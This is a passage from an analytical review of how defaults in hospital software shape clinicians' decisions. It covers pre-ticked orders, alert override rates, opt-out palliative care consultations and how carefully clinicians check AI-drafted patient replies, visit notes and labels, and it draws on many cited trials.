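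A gain of seven points is small compared with the effects of most pre-ticked boxes in hospitals, which ranged from 16 to 58 points. But those studies mostly compared a ticked box with an unticked one, while this trial compared a ticked box with a question clinicians had to answer. Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation experiment also found that an opt-out default had little more effect than requiring an active choice. Many clinicians also had objections, since even with the box ticked, more than half of admissions had no NSAID order by the end of the first full day.

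Clinicians who had to answer the question ordered NSAIDs in 22% of admissions in the earlier trial and 36% in the later one, so something other than the design had changed. For example, the later trial excluded neurosurgery because of the risk of bleeding around the spinal cord. The two trials therefore can't be combined to show that pre-ticking raised orders from 22% to 43%.

The default also raised orders for patients who should not have had the drug. Among patients with a recorded contraindication, the share with an NSAID order rose from 18% (214 of 1,191) with the required answer to 25% (335 of 1,346) with the ticked box. Subtracting those patients from the totals gives a rise from 43% to 49% for everyone else. The ticked box therefore raised orders by about as many percentage points for unsuitable patients as for suitable ones, although text beside the order listed the main contraindications.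 Bongiovanni and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths or kidney injuries, but also no fall in opioid use, which promoting NSAIDs was meant to reduce.

### What override rates measure

Most hospital alerts are ordinary warnings, which clinicians usually dismiss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. They overrode 81.3% of all the hospital's interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that halt work until someone responds.

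Other hospitals have similar figures. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* gives an override rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. For drug interaction warnings, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a rate of 92% and cites other recent studies with rates between 91% and 96%. Early studies found rates of 58% to 95%, so two decades of development have not made clinicians more likely to follow these warnings.

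Clinicians spend little time on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose hospital staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or about five seconds per alert.

These figures have possible explanations other than distrust of the software, though they are often taken as evidence of it. Many alerts have little bearing on the patient. In Birmingham, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. A doctor can trust the software to read the allergy list correctly and still prescribe a drug the patient took safely last month.

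Irrelevance does not fully explain the Birmingham figures. Doctors overrode 98.8% of alerts when the patient had no record of taking the drug and 98.9% when the patient had taken it before. If they were weighing each alert, the gap should have been wider. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Masud and colleagues suggest that overriding may have become automatic, and a long run of irrelevant alerts could teach doctors that habit.

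The Birmingham software requires doctors to give a reason when they override an alert, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". But physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default one. The recorded reasons may therefore partly reflect the software's default rather than why doctors overrode the alert.

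Some alerts also reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears if a physician starts reviewing a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. A physician who dismisses it may still agree that somebody should complete the review. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, adds duplicate messages and known exceptions as ordinary reasons for overriding an alert.

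Override rates also depend on what the software requires doctors to do after an alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital had flagged as inappropriate. The system stopped 0.99% of the flagged prescriptions when doctors saw only a reminder, 54.2% when they had to either revise the prescription or document a reason for keeping it, and 96.9% when they had to revise it.

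The hospital did not assign these levels at random, and doctors responded very differently to different kinds of error. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Part of the gap between levels may therefore reflect the kinds of error each one covered. The jump from 1% to 97% is also hard to read as a measure of trust, because doctors had almost no choice at the strictest level.

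Doctors do follow some ordinary alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain NSAIDs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) between 2020 and 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken an NSAID before and, by subtraction, about 96% for other patients. A patient's history with the drug made a large difference here but almost none to the override rate in Birmingham. The reason may be that this alert was rare and gave doctors information they could not have got from seeing the patient.

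### Consultations that go ahead unless someone cancels

An opt-out order makes the recommended action the default. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested this with palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Eleven American hospitals began with usual care, in which a clinician had to order a consultation. They then switched, in a random sequence, to software that automatically ordered one for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Clinicians could cancel the order.

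The main analysis covered the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. Of these, 16.6% had a consultation under usual care and 43.9% had one with the automatic order, which also led to consultations about a day earlier. Raeke (2024), in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, reports that clinicians cancelled the order for fewer than 10% of patients.

The cancellation rate for palliative care was below 10% and the override rate for drug warnings was above 90%, but in both cases clinicians left the default alone more than nine times in ten. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that doctors trust advice on palliative care more than advice on allergies.

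The order stayed in place for over 90% of patients, but fewer than half saw a specialist. Raeke suggests the hospitals may have had too few palliative care staff, since the trial did not require them to hire more. This may also be why the automatic order did not shorten hospital stays, the trial's main goal. Raeke reports a further analysis in which consultations cut the typical stay by 9.6% for patients who had one only because of the default. Nobody can identify those patients, so the estimate rests on statistical assumptions.

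The automatic order did make patients more likely to be discharged to a hospice and to have a do-not-resuscitate order at discharge. The share who died in hospital was similar under both systems.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, added an algorithm to choose the patients. They randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. At seven, the algorithm scored patients with advanced cancer on their need for palliative care, and the software messaged the clinician of each patient who scored high enough. Unless the clinician replied within 48 hours with a reason for opting out, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered an appointment.

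Clinicians did not opt out for 265 of the 296 patients (89.5%), and 166 of those patients accepted the nurse's offer. Within 12 weeks, 130 of the 296 (43.9%) had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the clinics with usual care. Among patients who died, 6.5% received chemotherapy or similar treatment in their last two weeks of life, compared with 16.1% at the usual-care clinics. Quality of life did not detectably improve.

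The increase cannot be attributed to the default alone, because the usual-care clinics also lacked the messages about which patients qualified and the nurse's calls. The 89.5% is also not a reliable measure of what clinicians thought of the algorithm, since it includes any patient whose clinician never opened the message. When clinicians opted out, the most common reason was that the patient's symptoms were not severe enough.

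### Prompts for statins and written reasons for antibiotics

In *Effect of Passive Choice and Active Choice Interventions*, Adusumalli, Westover and colleagues (2021) tested alerts about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They randomised 82 cardiologists at Penn Medicine, with 11,693 patients, to three groups. One group had an alert they had to open themselves, another had a pop-up they had to accept or decline, and a control group had neither.

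Neither alert significantly raised the share of patients on the recommended dose. The estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points for the alert that cardiologists had to open and 2.4 points (interval −0.6 to 5.0) for the pop-up. The pop-up raised the share by 3.8 points among patients who already had cardiovascular disease, but this was the only significant result among several subgroups, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

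When Penn Medicine surveyed the cardiologists afterwards, only about a quarter of those who had to open the alert remembered seeing it, while every respondent in the pop-up group remembered theirs. So the pop-up got their attention without changing most of their decisions. Some cardiologists thought the pop-up was an error because the patient already took a statin, but it was recommending a different dose.

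A later trial in primary care had better results. Adusumalli, Kanter and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Nudges to Clinicians, Patients, or Both to Increase Statin Prescribing*, randomised 28 practices and counted how many patients started a statin at their visit. An active-choice prompt for clinicians raised the rate by 5.5 percentage points (interval 3.4 to 7.8) over usual care. Before adjustment, the rates were 13.0% with the prompt and 7.3% under usual care. Text messages to patients had no significant effect on their own.

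The 5.5 points are the combined effect of the prompt and monthly feedback comparing the clinicians' prescribing with their peers'. The two trials also measured different things. The primary care trial counted new prescriptions, whereas about 40% of the cardiologists' patients were already on the recommended dose when their trial began.

Other alert trials have had equally mixed results. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (McErlean, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 randomised trials. In one, English family doctors saw a prompt for patients who might need a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, and had to give a reason if they did not start one. The prompt made no significant difference. In an American trial with a similar aim, doctors could prescribe from the alert or decline with a reason, and new prescriptions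 within 48 hours rose from 7.7% to 15.4%.

Requiring a written reason can also discourage a treatment. In 2016, Meeker and colleagues reported a trial in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles that aimed to cut antibiotic prescriptions for coughs, colds and other infections that antibiotics do not help. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, most earlier efforts had assumed that doctors did not know the guidelines. The researchers thought many doctors did know them, in which case more education would achieve little.

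Some practices used software that prompted clinicians to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic in these cases. Over 18 months, their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, MDedge reports in *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The rate in the control practices also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the effect of the prompts was about 7 points (18 minus 11).

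AAFP, the American family doctors' association, attributes the fall in the control group to clinicians knowing they were being observed. All the clinicians had also been trained in the guidelines when they joined, which may have contributed. Emails comparing clinicians with their peers reduced prescribing by 5.2 points relative to the control group. Order sets that merely suggested other treatments had no significant effect.

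The justification prompt made prescribing an antibiotic more work than not prescribing one. It also let colleagues read the doctor's reason, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the extra typing and how much from the prospect of having to defend a weak reason.

### A diabetes alert that worked in a pilot and failed in a trial

Drugs that push blood sugar too low can harm older people with type 2 diabetes, for example by causing falls. Guidelines therefore advise doctors to treat many of these patients less intensively. NYU Langone Health in New York built six software tools to encourage this, including a drug list with metformin, a safer option, at the top. In a pilot at two clinics, the share of patients whose treatment followed the guidelines rose by about 5.1 percentage points.

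The randomised trial across the health system's primary care clinics found no significant difference at 6, 12 or 18 months. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in comments clinicians typed into one of the tools. This tool was an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered or refilled a diabetes drug for a patient aged 75 or over whose treatment looked too intensive. It recommended a lower dose or a switch to metformin, but clinicians could dismiss it and go ahead with the original prescription.

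The alert's rules and wording did not change between the pilot and the trial, so a redesign does not explain the failure. Clinicians at the pilot clinics had helped refine the tools, so they may have been more receptive than their colleagues elsewhere. The trial also began in March 2020, as COVID-19 reached New York. The pilot's 5-point gain at two clinics could also have been partly luck.

Clinicians commented on only 764 of 66,634 alerts (1.2%) between 2016 and 2023, so the comments may not represent everyone who dismissed an alert. The most common theme, in 308 comments, was disagreement with the guideline. *When Nudges Don't Budge* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis, divides such comments into 160 in which clinicians thought the patient was doing well on the current treatment, 78 in which they objected to the guideline or the alert itself, and 76 in which they cited another medical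 reason, such as kidney disease. These clinicians had considered the advice before rejecting it, so not every override is automatic.

Another 203 comments were about how the alert fit into the clinician's work. In 125 of them, the clinician said that someone else, such as an endocrinologist, managed the patient's diabetes. In 89, the clinician wanted to wait for a blood test or the next appointment. A clinician who gives either reason may still agree that the patient needs less medication. The odds that a clinician acted on the alert were also about 32% lower when other alerts appeared during the same visit.

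Another alert at the same health system had much better results. In a trial included in the review by McErlean and colleagues, NYU Langone cardiologists saw an alert when a patient with heart failure was missing a recommended drug, and could prescribe it or enter a reason for not doing so. They prescribed it to 29.6% of these patients, compared with 11.7% without the alert. This alert went to specialists in the patient's condition, and it recommended starting a drug, which may be easier than persuading a patient to stop one.

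In 69 comments on the diabetes alert, the patient was the obstacle. One man had discussed the guideline with his doctor and understood it, but he had never had an episode of low blood sugar and asked to continue his treatment.

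## AI-drafted messages, notes and labels

An alert proposes one action, whereas a language model can write a whole document for a professional to sign or send, such as a reply to a patient, the record of a visit, a set of billing codes or a prescription. The professional reads the draft and accepts, edits or discards it, and nothing is final until they sign or send it.

A draft is a default if it becomes the reply when the professional changes nothing. Suppose a patient writes in about nausea, and the doctor opens the message to find a reply already in the answer box. If the doctor clicks "send" without editing, the patient receives the model's words, so this draft is a default. In other systems, the draft appears next to two buttons, "use draft" and "start blank". That draft is an offer, because it doesn't enter the reply unless the doctor clicks "use draft".

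An AI-drafted reply becomes a default once the doctor clicks "use draft", because every sentence then stays in unless the doctor deletes or rewrites it. The doctor decides both whether to use the draft and how closely to check it. A doctor who is selective about which drafts to use may still check them carelessly.

### Faulty replies that doctors sent

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well doctors check drafted replies. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

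- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors missed each error in AI-drafted patient messages, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor addressed all four.

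At least one doctor in five edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, since at least 65% missed each error but at most 45% sent the draft unedited. A hospital that counts every edited draft as checked will overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so a doctor could reasonably call the drafts accurate in general and still have failed to read the other four properly. The ratings therefore don't establish that too much trust caused the misses. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful.

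The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway, so the miss rates don't show how many errors the drafts caused. And the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies.

### Drafts that clinicians discard

In everyday practice, clinicians ignore most AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Overall, they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model had raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

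The New York software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to look past when a message needed no reply. The drafts still shortened the time to answer a message by about 7%.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found similar rates elsewhere. Clinicians used 12% of drafts in one health system and 20% in another. In a third, the rate was 17.5% and rose to 35.8% in a follow-up period that added nurses. Clinicians in that system used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If the 17.5% and the 2.6% are both shares of all drafts, about one used draft in seven went out almost unchanged.

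*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed both decisions at a Dutch teaching hospital. The hospital's software let clinicians start from the draft or a blank reply, but did not let them send the draft immediately. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies, 529 of which (58%) started from the draft.

That figure overstates how much they used the drafts. In 302 of the 529 replies, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft, and some of these clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. Only the remaining 227, a quarter of all replies, kept a meaningful amount of the draft. Their median overlap with the draft was 86% on one measure of shared words and 51% on a stricter one, compared with 16% and 1% for replies that started blank.

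Using a draft did not significantly reduce total time. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, against 88 seconds for those who started from a blank reply, but they took longer to begin, and the totals were 153 and 157 seconds. Use of drafts varied widely between specialties, even though the model had the same instructions for all of them. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, so a hospital-wide average can hide departments where the draft is the normal starting point.

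### How close a draft comes to what the clinician would write

Low use could mean that the drafts were poor, or that clinicians wanted to say something else. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) tried to estimate the editing work without showing clinicians the drafts. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. They used most of a pool of 146,000 real exchanges to train models, and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

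The method gives each draft two scores. Precision is the share of the draft that matches something in the clinician's reply, so a low score means a lot to delete. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, so a low score means a lot to add. The team combined them as

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt describing the themes of a good reply, did best. Its precision was 0.20, its recall 0.43 and its average F1 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. Their interpretation assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one, and it leaves out the time spent reading the draft.

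The best model matched a given clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague would. When the team used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another, F1 averaged only 0.24. Many different replies to the same message can be acceptable, so a low score is weak evidence that a draft is bad.

A draft can also change what the patient reads without containing any error, because a clinician who would have written something quite different may find it good enough and send it. The Dutch clinicians who kept a draft kept at least half its wording by either measure, while only a fifth of the wording in the best Dartmouth draft matched what the clinician wrote unaided. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies measured overlap differently and the Dutch clinicians had chosen which drafts to keep.

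The drafts' content differed most from clinicians' replies in how often they asked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Three small models, without special training or prompting, asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts and about medication in 5%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The gap in questions is wide, though some of the clinicians wrote with a list of themes to guide them, which may have prompted extra questions.

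Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

All the models in the analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and drafts from newer ones may include more questions. Training can also change this, since the team's own method increased the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2% to 29%.

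### How low use and light checking fit together

The number of faulty replies that reach patients depends on both of the clinician's decisions:

*faulty replies sent* = drafts × share used × share of used drafts with an error × share of those errors missed.

Suppose a hospital's software writes 1,000 drafts, clinicians use 20% of them, and 5% of the used drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians miss two thirds of those errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, they send about seven faulty replies (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.67). Discarding the other 800 drafts limits the number of faulty replies but doesn't improve the checking of the 200 that are used. If better prompts doubled the share of drafts used and left the other two rates unchanged, the number of faulty replies would also double.

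Clinicians in practice may do better than this, because they can discard a draft that looks wrong, which would leave fewer errors in the drafts they use. Biro's two-thirds figure comes from doctors who had to review every draft, and it may not hold when clinicians choose which drafts to use. Their light editing may often be justified, since people tend to pick the drafts that need the least work. Logs from live systems do not mark which drafts were wrong, so only an experiment with known errors can show whether clinicians edit lightly because the drafts are good or because they read them carelessly.

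Omissions make checking harder. A doctor can see a wrong dose on the page, but nothing in the reply about nausea points to the missing question about pregnancy. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that reviewers have to notice missing information instead of correcting the text in front of them. This is plausible, though Biro's results give it little support. Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including a misspelled drug name in plain view.

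### What clinicians change in visit notes

Many American clinics now use software that drafts visit notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Doctors edit these notes less than they edit message drafts, perhaps because the notes draw on what they said themselves.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes. The supplier had editing data for 960 of them. In these notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study at another medical group, clinicians reported submitting 21.1% of 494 notes without editing.

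Physicians may leave a note unedited because it needs no changes. The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found nothing wrong with 68% of them. Omissions were the most common error, affecting 18% of the notes, compared with 11.5% for invented content. About 5% of notes had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians rated notes of their own visits, usually within hours, and were asked directly whether anything was missing. Physicians aren't asked this when they sign notes at the end of the day. The 18% may be too low, because it leaves out anything the physicians had forgotten.

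*For the record* cites evidence that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a far better result than Biro's, but the tasks differ. A doctor checking a note can compare it with a conversation that has just taken place, whereas a doctor checking a reply has to work out the right answer.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted the changes into 713 edits, some of which touched more than one kind of content:

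| Content of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

Most edits therefore changed clinical content. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Other edits added details that a specialist needs, replaced conversational phrases with medical terms, or moved text to the right part of the note. Clinicians also softened claims, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited and did not check whether the draft or the correction was right, so the shares describe the kinds of edits clinicians make and can't be used to estimate how many errors get through.

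In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group asked 30 clinicians at Irvine why they edited the notes. Across primary care and specialists combined, 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies. More mentioned making the note specific and complete enough for their specialty (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25), or making it concise and professional (26).

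Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and several clinicians complained that the software turned tentative diagnoses into firm ones. Clinicians also edited drafts for insurance and legal reasons. A neurosurgeon might add how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because an insurer would not approve an operation without that information. Rheumatologists preferred "low suspicion for lupus" to "it's not lupus" as legal protection.

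These answers make editing rates hard to interpret. Clinicians may heavily edit an accurate note because it is too long, or lightly edit one that still lacks something important. Most of the 30 had also recorded more than 50 visits with the software, so the sample largely leaves out clinicians who tried it and gave up.

### Labels that leave less for people to add

An earlier experiment measured what people fail to add when software has already done part of the work. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training to label the medical terms in hospital notes. The paper calls them clinicians, though 14 were still medical students. They had to find each relevant phrase and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. This takes some judgment because "MS", for example, can mean multiple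 sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

In the first stage, participants highlighted a phrase themselves, and some of them then saw ten suggested labels. This group used the suggestions sensibly, searching beyond the list only 17% of the time when it contained the right label, but more than 80% of the time when the phrase was too difficult for the software. The researchers also removed some correct labels that the software would normally have found. For these phrases, the group searched only 73% of the time and chose the correct label for an average of 53%, compared with 76% for the other groups. Participants had learned when to rely on the tool, which led them to make more mistakes when it failed unexpectedly.

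In the second stage, the software marked about three quarters of the phrases in advance and filled in a label for each. Participants could accept a label with one click, change it or delete it, so the design falls somewhere between an offer and a default. They accepted correct labels more than 99% of the time, but the median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Ten people accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough. One group also saw wrongly marked phrases, and its members kept a third of them on average. Flagging the software's lower-confidence labels made no noticeable difference.

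The pre-filled labels most clearly affected how many phrases participants found that the software had left unmarked. Participants with pre-filled labels found a median of 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for those without them. The group without labels had only three people, so this comparison is weak evidence. The researchers also compared each person's results with their own from the first stage, which is better evidence. People who now had pre-filled labels found 12% fewer such phrases on average, while those without found 4% more.

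Participants did not notice the change. All said the pre-filled labels made the remaining phrases easier to label, and one reported having more energy for the unmarked text. This is a reason for some caution about surveys in which clinicians say drafts free them to concentrate on what matters.

Participants with pre-filled labels still ended up with slightly more correct labels in total, because the software marked phrases that people working alone would have missed. However, they missed more of the phrases that the software had not marked. Ansher and colleagues found that pre-ticked order sets also prevented some errors and introduced others, but here the new errors were labels that people left out.

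This is early work with low stakes. The software marked phrases by matching them against a medical vocabulary, and a current language model would leave far fewer gaps. It is difficult to predict from 18 participants whether people would then look more or less carefully for the remaining ones.

### Orders queued from the conversation

Drafting software has begun to prepare orders as well as notes. In February 2026 Epic, a large American supplier of medical record software, released AI Charting, which listens to a visit, drafts the note and "queues up orders based on the conversation". Seven healthcare organisations were already using it, according to TechTarget.

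Epic describes the orders as queued, while TechTarget describes them as recommended. If one signature releases everything in the queue, each order is an opt-out default, like a pre-ticked box, but if the doctor has to select each order before signing, it is an offer. As with alerts, an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which design produced it.

A queued order has one advantage over a pre-ticked box in an order set because it comes from the patient's own visit. Some clinicians at Irvine asked for software that would enter a prescription once they had mentioned it. But clinicians at the same hospital corrected procedures, tests and orders most often in their notes. A doctor who says that a scan might be worth considering could find one waiting for a signature. In the Davis pilot, one draft note wrongly told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. If the system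 also queued orders, the same misunderstanding could put aspirin on the list for the doctor to sign.

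## Effort: the cost of changing what is already entered

A surgeon who would rather prescribe 12 tablets than the 30 on the screen has to do some work to change the number. The override rule treats that work as a single cost, *E*, but it has three parts:

*E* = physical effort + cognitive effort + procedural effort

*Physical* effort is the clicking and typing needed to change the entry. *Cognitive* effort is finding an alternative, such as by reading the chart to estimate how many tablets the patient needs. *Procedural* effort is what the institution requires for departing from the default, such as a written reason or a supervisor's approval.

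The surgeon spends physical and procedural effort only when changing the number. The cognitive effort comes earlier, before the surgeon knows whether 12 is better than 30, and the surgeon gains nothing from it if 30 turns out to be right. A hospital can therefore reduce an override to one click and still see few overrides, because people who never looked for an alternative have no reason to click.

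If people keep defaults because changing them takes effort, defaults should have less effect when they are easier to change and more effect when people are busier. If the effort is physical, the effect should grow with the number of keystrokes a change requires. If it is cognitive, defaults should have a strong effect where the alternative is hard to work out. If it is procedural, overrides should rise when the institution stops requiring a form or approval.

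Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021), in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, use a short formula to explain why time pressure matters. Suppose that thinking for *t* minutes improves a decision by *r*(*t*) points, and that each minute costs *c* points because other work is waiting. The best thinking time is the *t* that maximises

*r*(*t*) − *ct*.

As an invented example, let *r*(*t*) = 10*t* − *t*² for the first five minutes, so that each minute helps less than the one before. The best thinking time is (10 − *c*)/2 minutes, which is three minutes for a doctor on a quiet shift (*c* = 4) and one minute for a doctor on a busy shift (*c* = 8). Once *c* reaches 10, the best time is zero and the default stands. A heavier caseload raises *c*, so it should strengthen a default even if nothing on the screen changes.

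### Fifteen keystrokes

Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, compared the physical effort of keeping a default with that of changing it. They studied two New York organisations, Weill Cornell Medicine, a multispecialty academic practice, and the Institute for Family Health, which provides primary care to poorer patients. In 2018 both set the default for new short-acting opioid prescriptions to 12 tablets, a three-day supply in line with national guidelines. A prescription that followed the guideline took 9 keystrokes and clicks, and one that did not took 24. Prescribers could change the default without giving a reason.

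At Weill Cornell, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from about 12% to 31%. The share had already been rising, and after adjusting for that trend, Ancker and colleagues estimate an immediate increase of 11 percentage points (interval 8.5 to 13.9). At the Institute, where about 44% of prescriptions already met the guideline, they estimate an increase of 7 points (interval −2 to 17), which was not statistically significant.

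Ancker and colleagues suggest that the default had less effect at the Institute because its prescribers were already doing well. But more than half of the Institute's prescriptions were still for longer than three days. Dividing each site's estimated increase by its share of prescriptions longer than three days gives about 13% at both sites (11/88 and 7/56). The Institute wrote only about a fifth as many prescriptions as Weill Cornell, so its estimate is too imprecise to show that the default worked less well there.

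The new default saved typing even where prescribing hardly changed. The Institute's prescribers wrote 148 three-day prescriptions in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after. Each prescription took 24 keystrokes before the change and 9 after, so the total fell from 3,552 to 1,323, or by 63%. These totals are estimates, because two staff members counted the keystrokes by walking through the screens.

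The Institute is the better test of physical effort because its boxes were blank before the change. Every opioid prescription there used to take 24 keystrokes, and the change made only the three-day prescription quicker. At Weill Cornell, the new default also replaced some old defaults of 7 or 30 days, so the change removed a higher starting point as well as adding a shortcut. Both organisations emailed their staff about the guideline before the change, which may also have affected prescribing.

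### Making people supply the correction

Effort should also matter when a designer increases it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 American crowdworkers, who were not clinicians. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen group also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

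Participants who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues describe this tendency to avoid the extra work as weak. It did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 68% for these participants and 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

Accuracy held up because the extra work also discouraged people from rejecting figures that were right. The researchers scored seven of the ten tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one, so

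*change in accuracy* = 3/7 × fall in mistaken rejections − 4/7 × rise in missed errors,

with both rates in percentage points. For accuracy to rise at all, mistaken rejections must have fallen by over a third more than missed errors rose. That is a good trade when both mistakes cost the same. In a clinic, a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary correction, and the same change in behaviour could leave patients worse off.

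Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Trust therefore seems to have mattered as well as effort, although the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make participants more careful with the rest.

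Half the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence that something besides effort held them back, because the bonus was small, most people could not win it, and some errors were too difficult for them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

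The experiment does not separate the effort of entering the right figure from the effort of finding it, since a participant who has to enter it must do both. It also had no group that worked without suggested figures, so it can't show how many errors people would have made unaided.

### Is it the clicking or the thinking?

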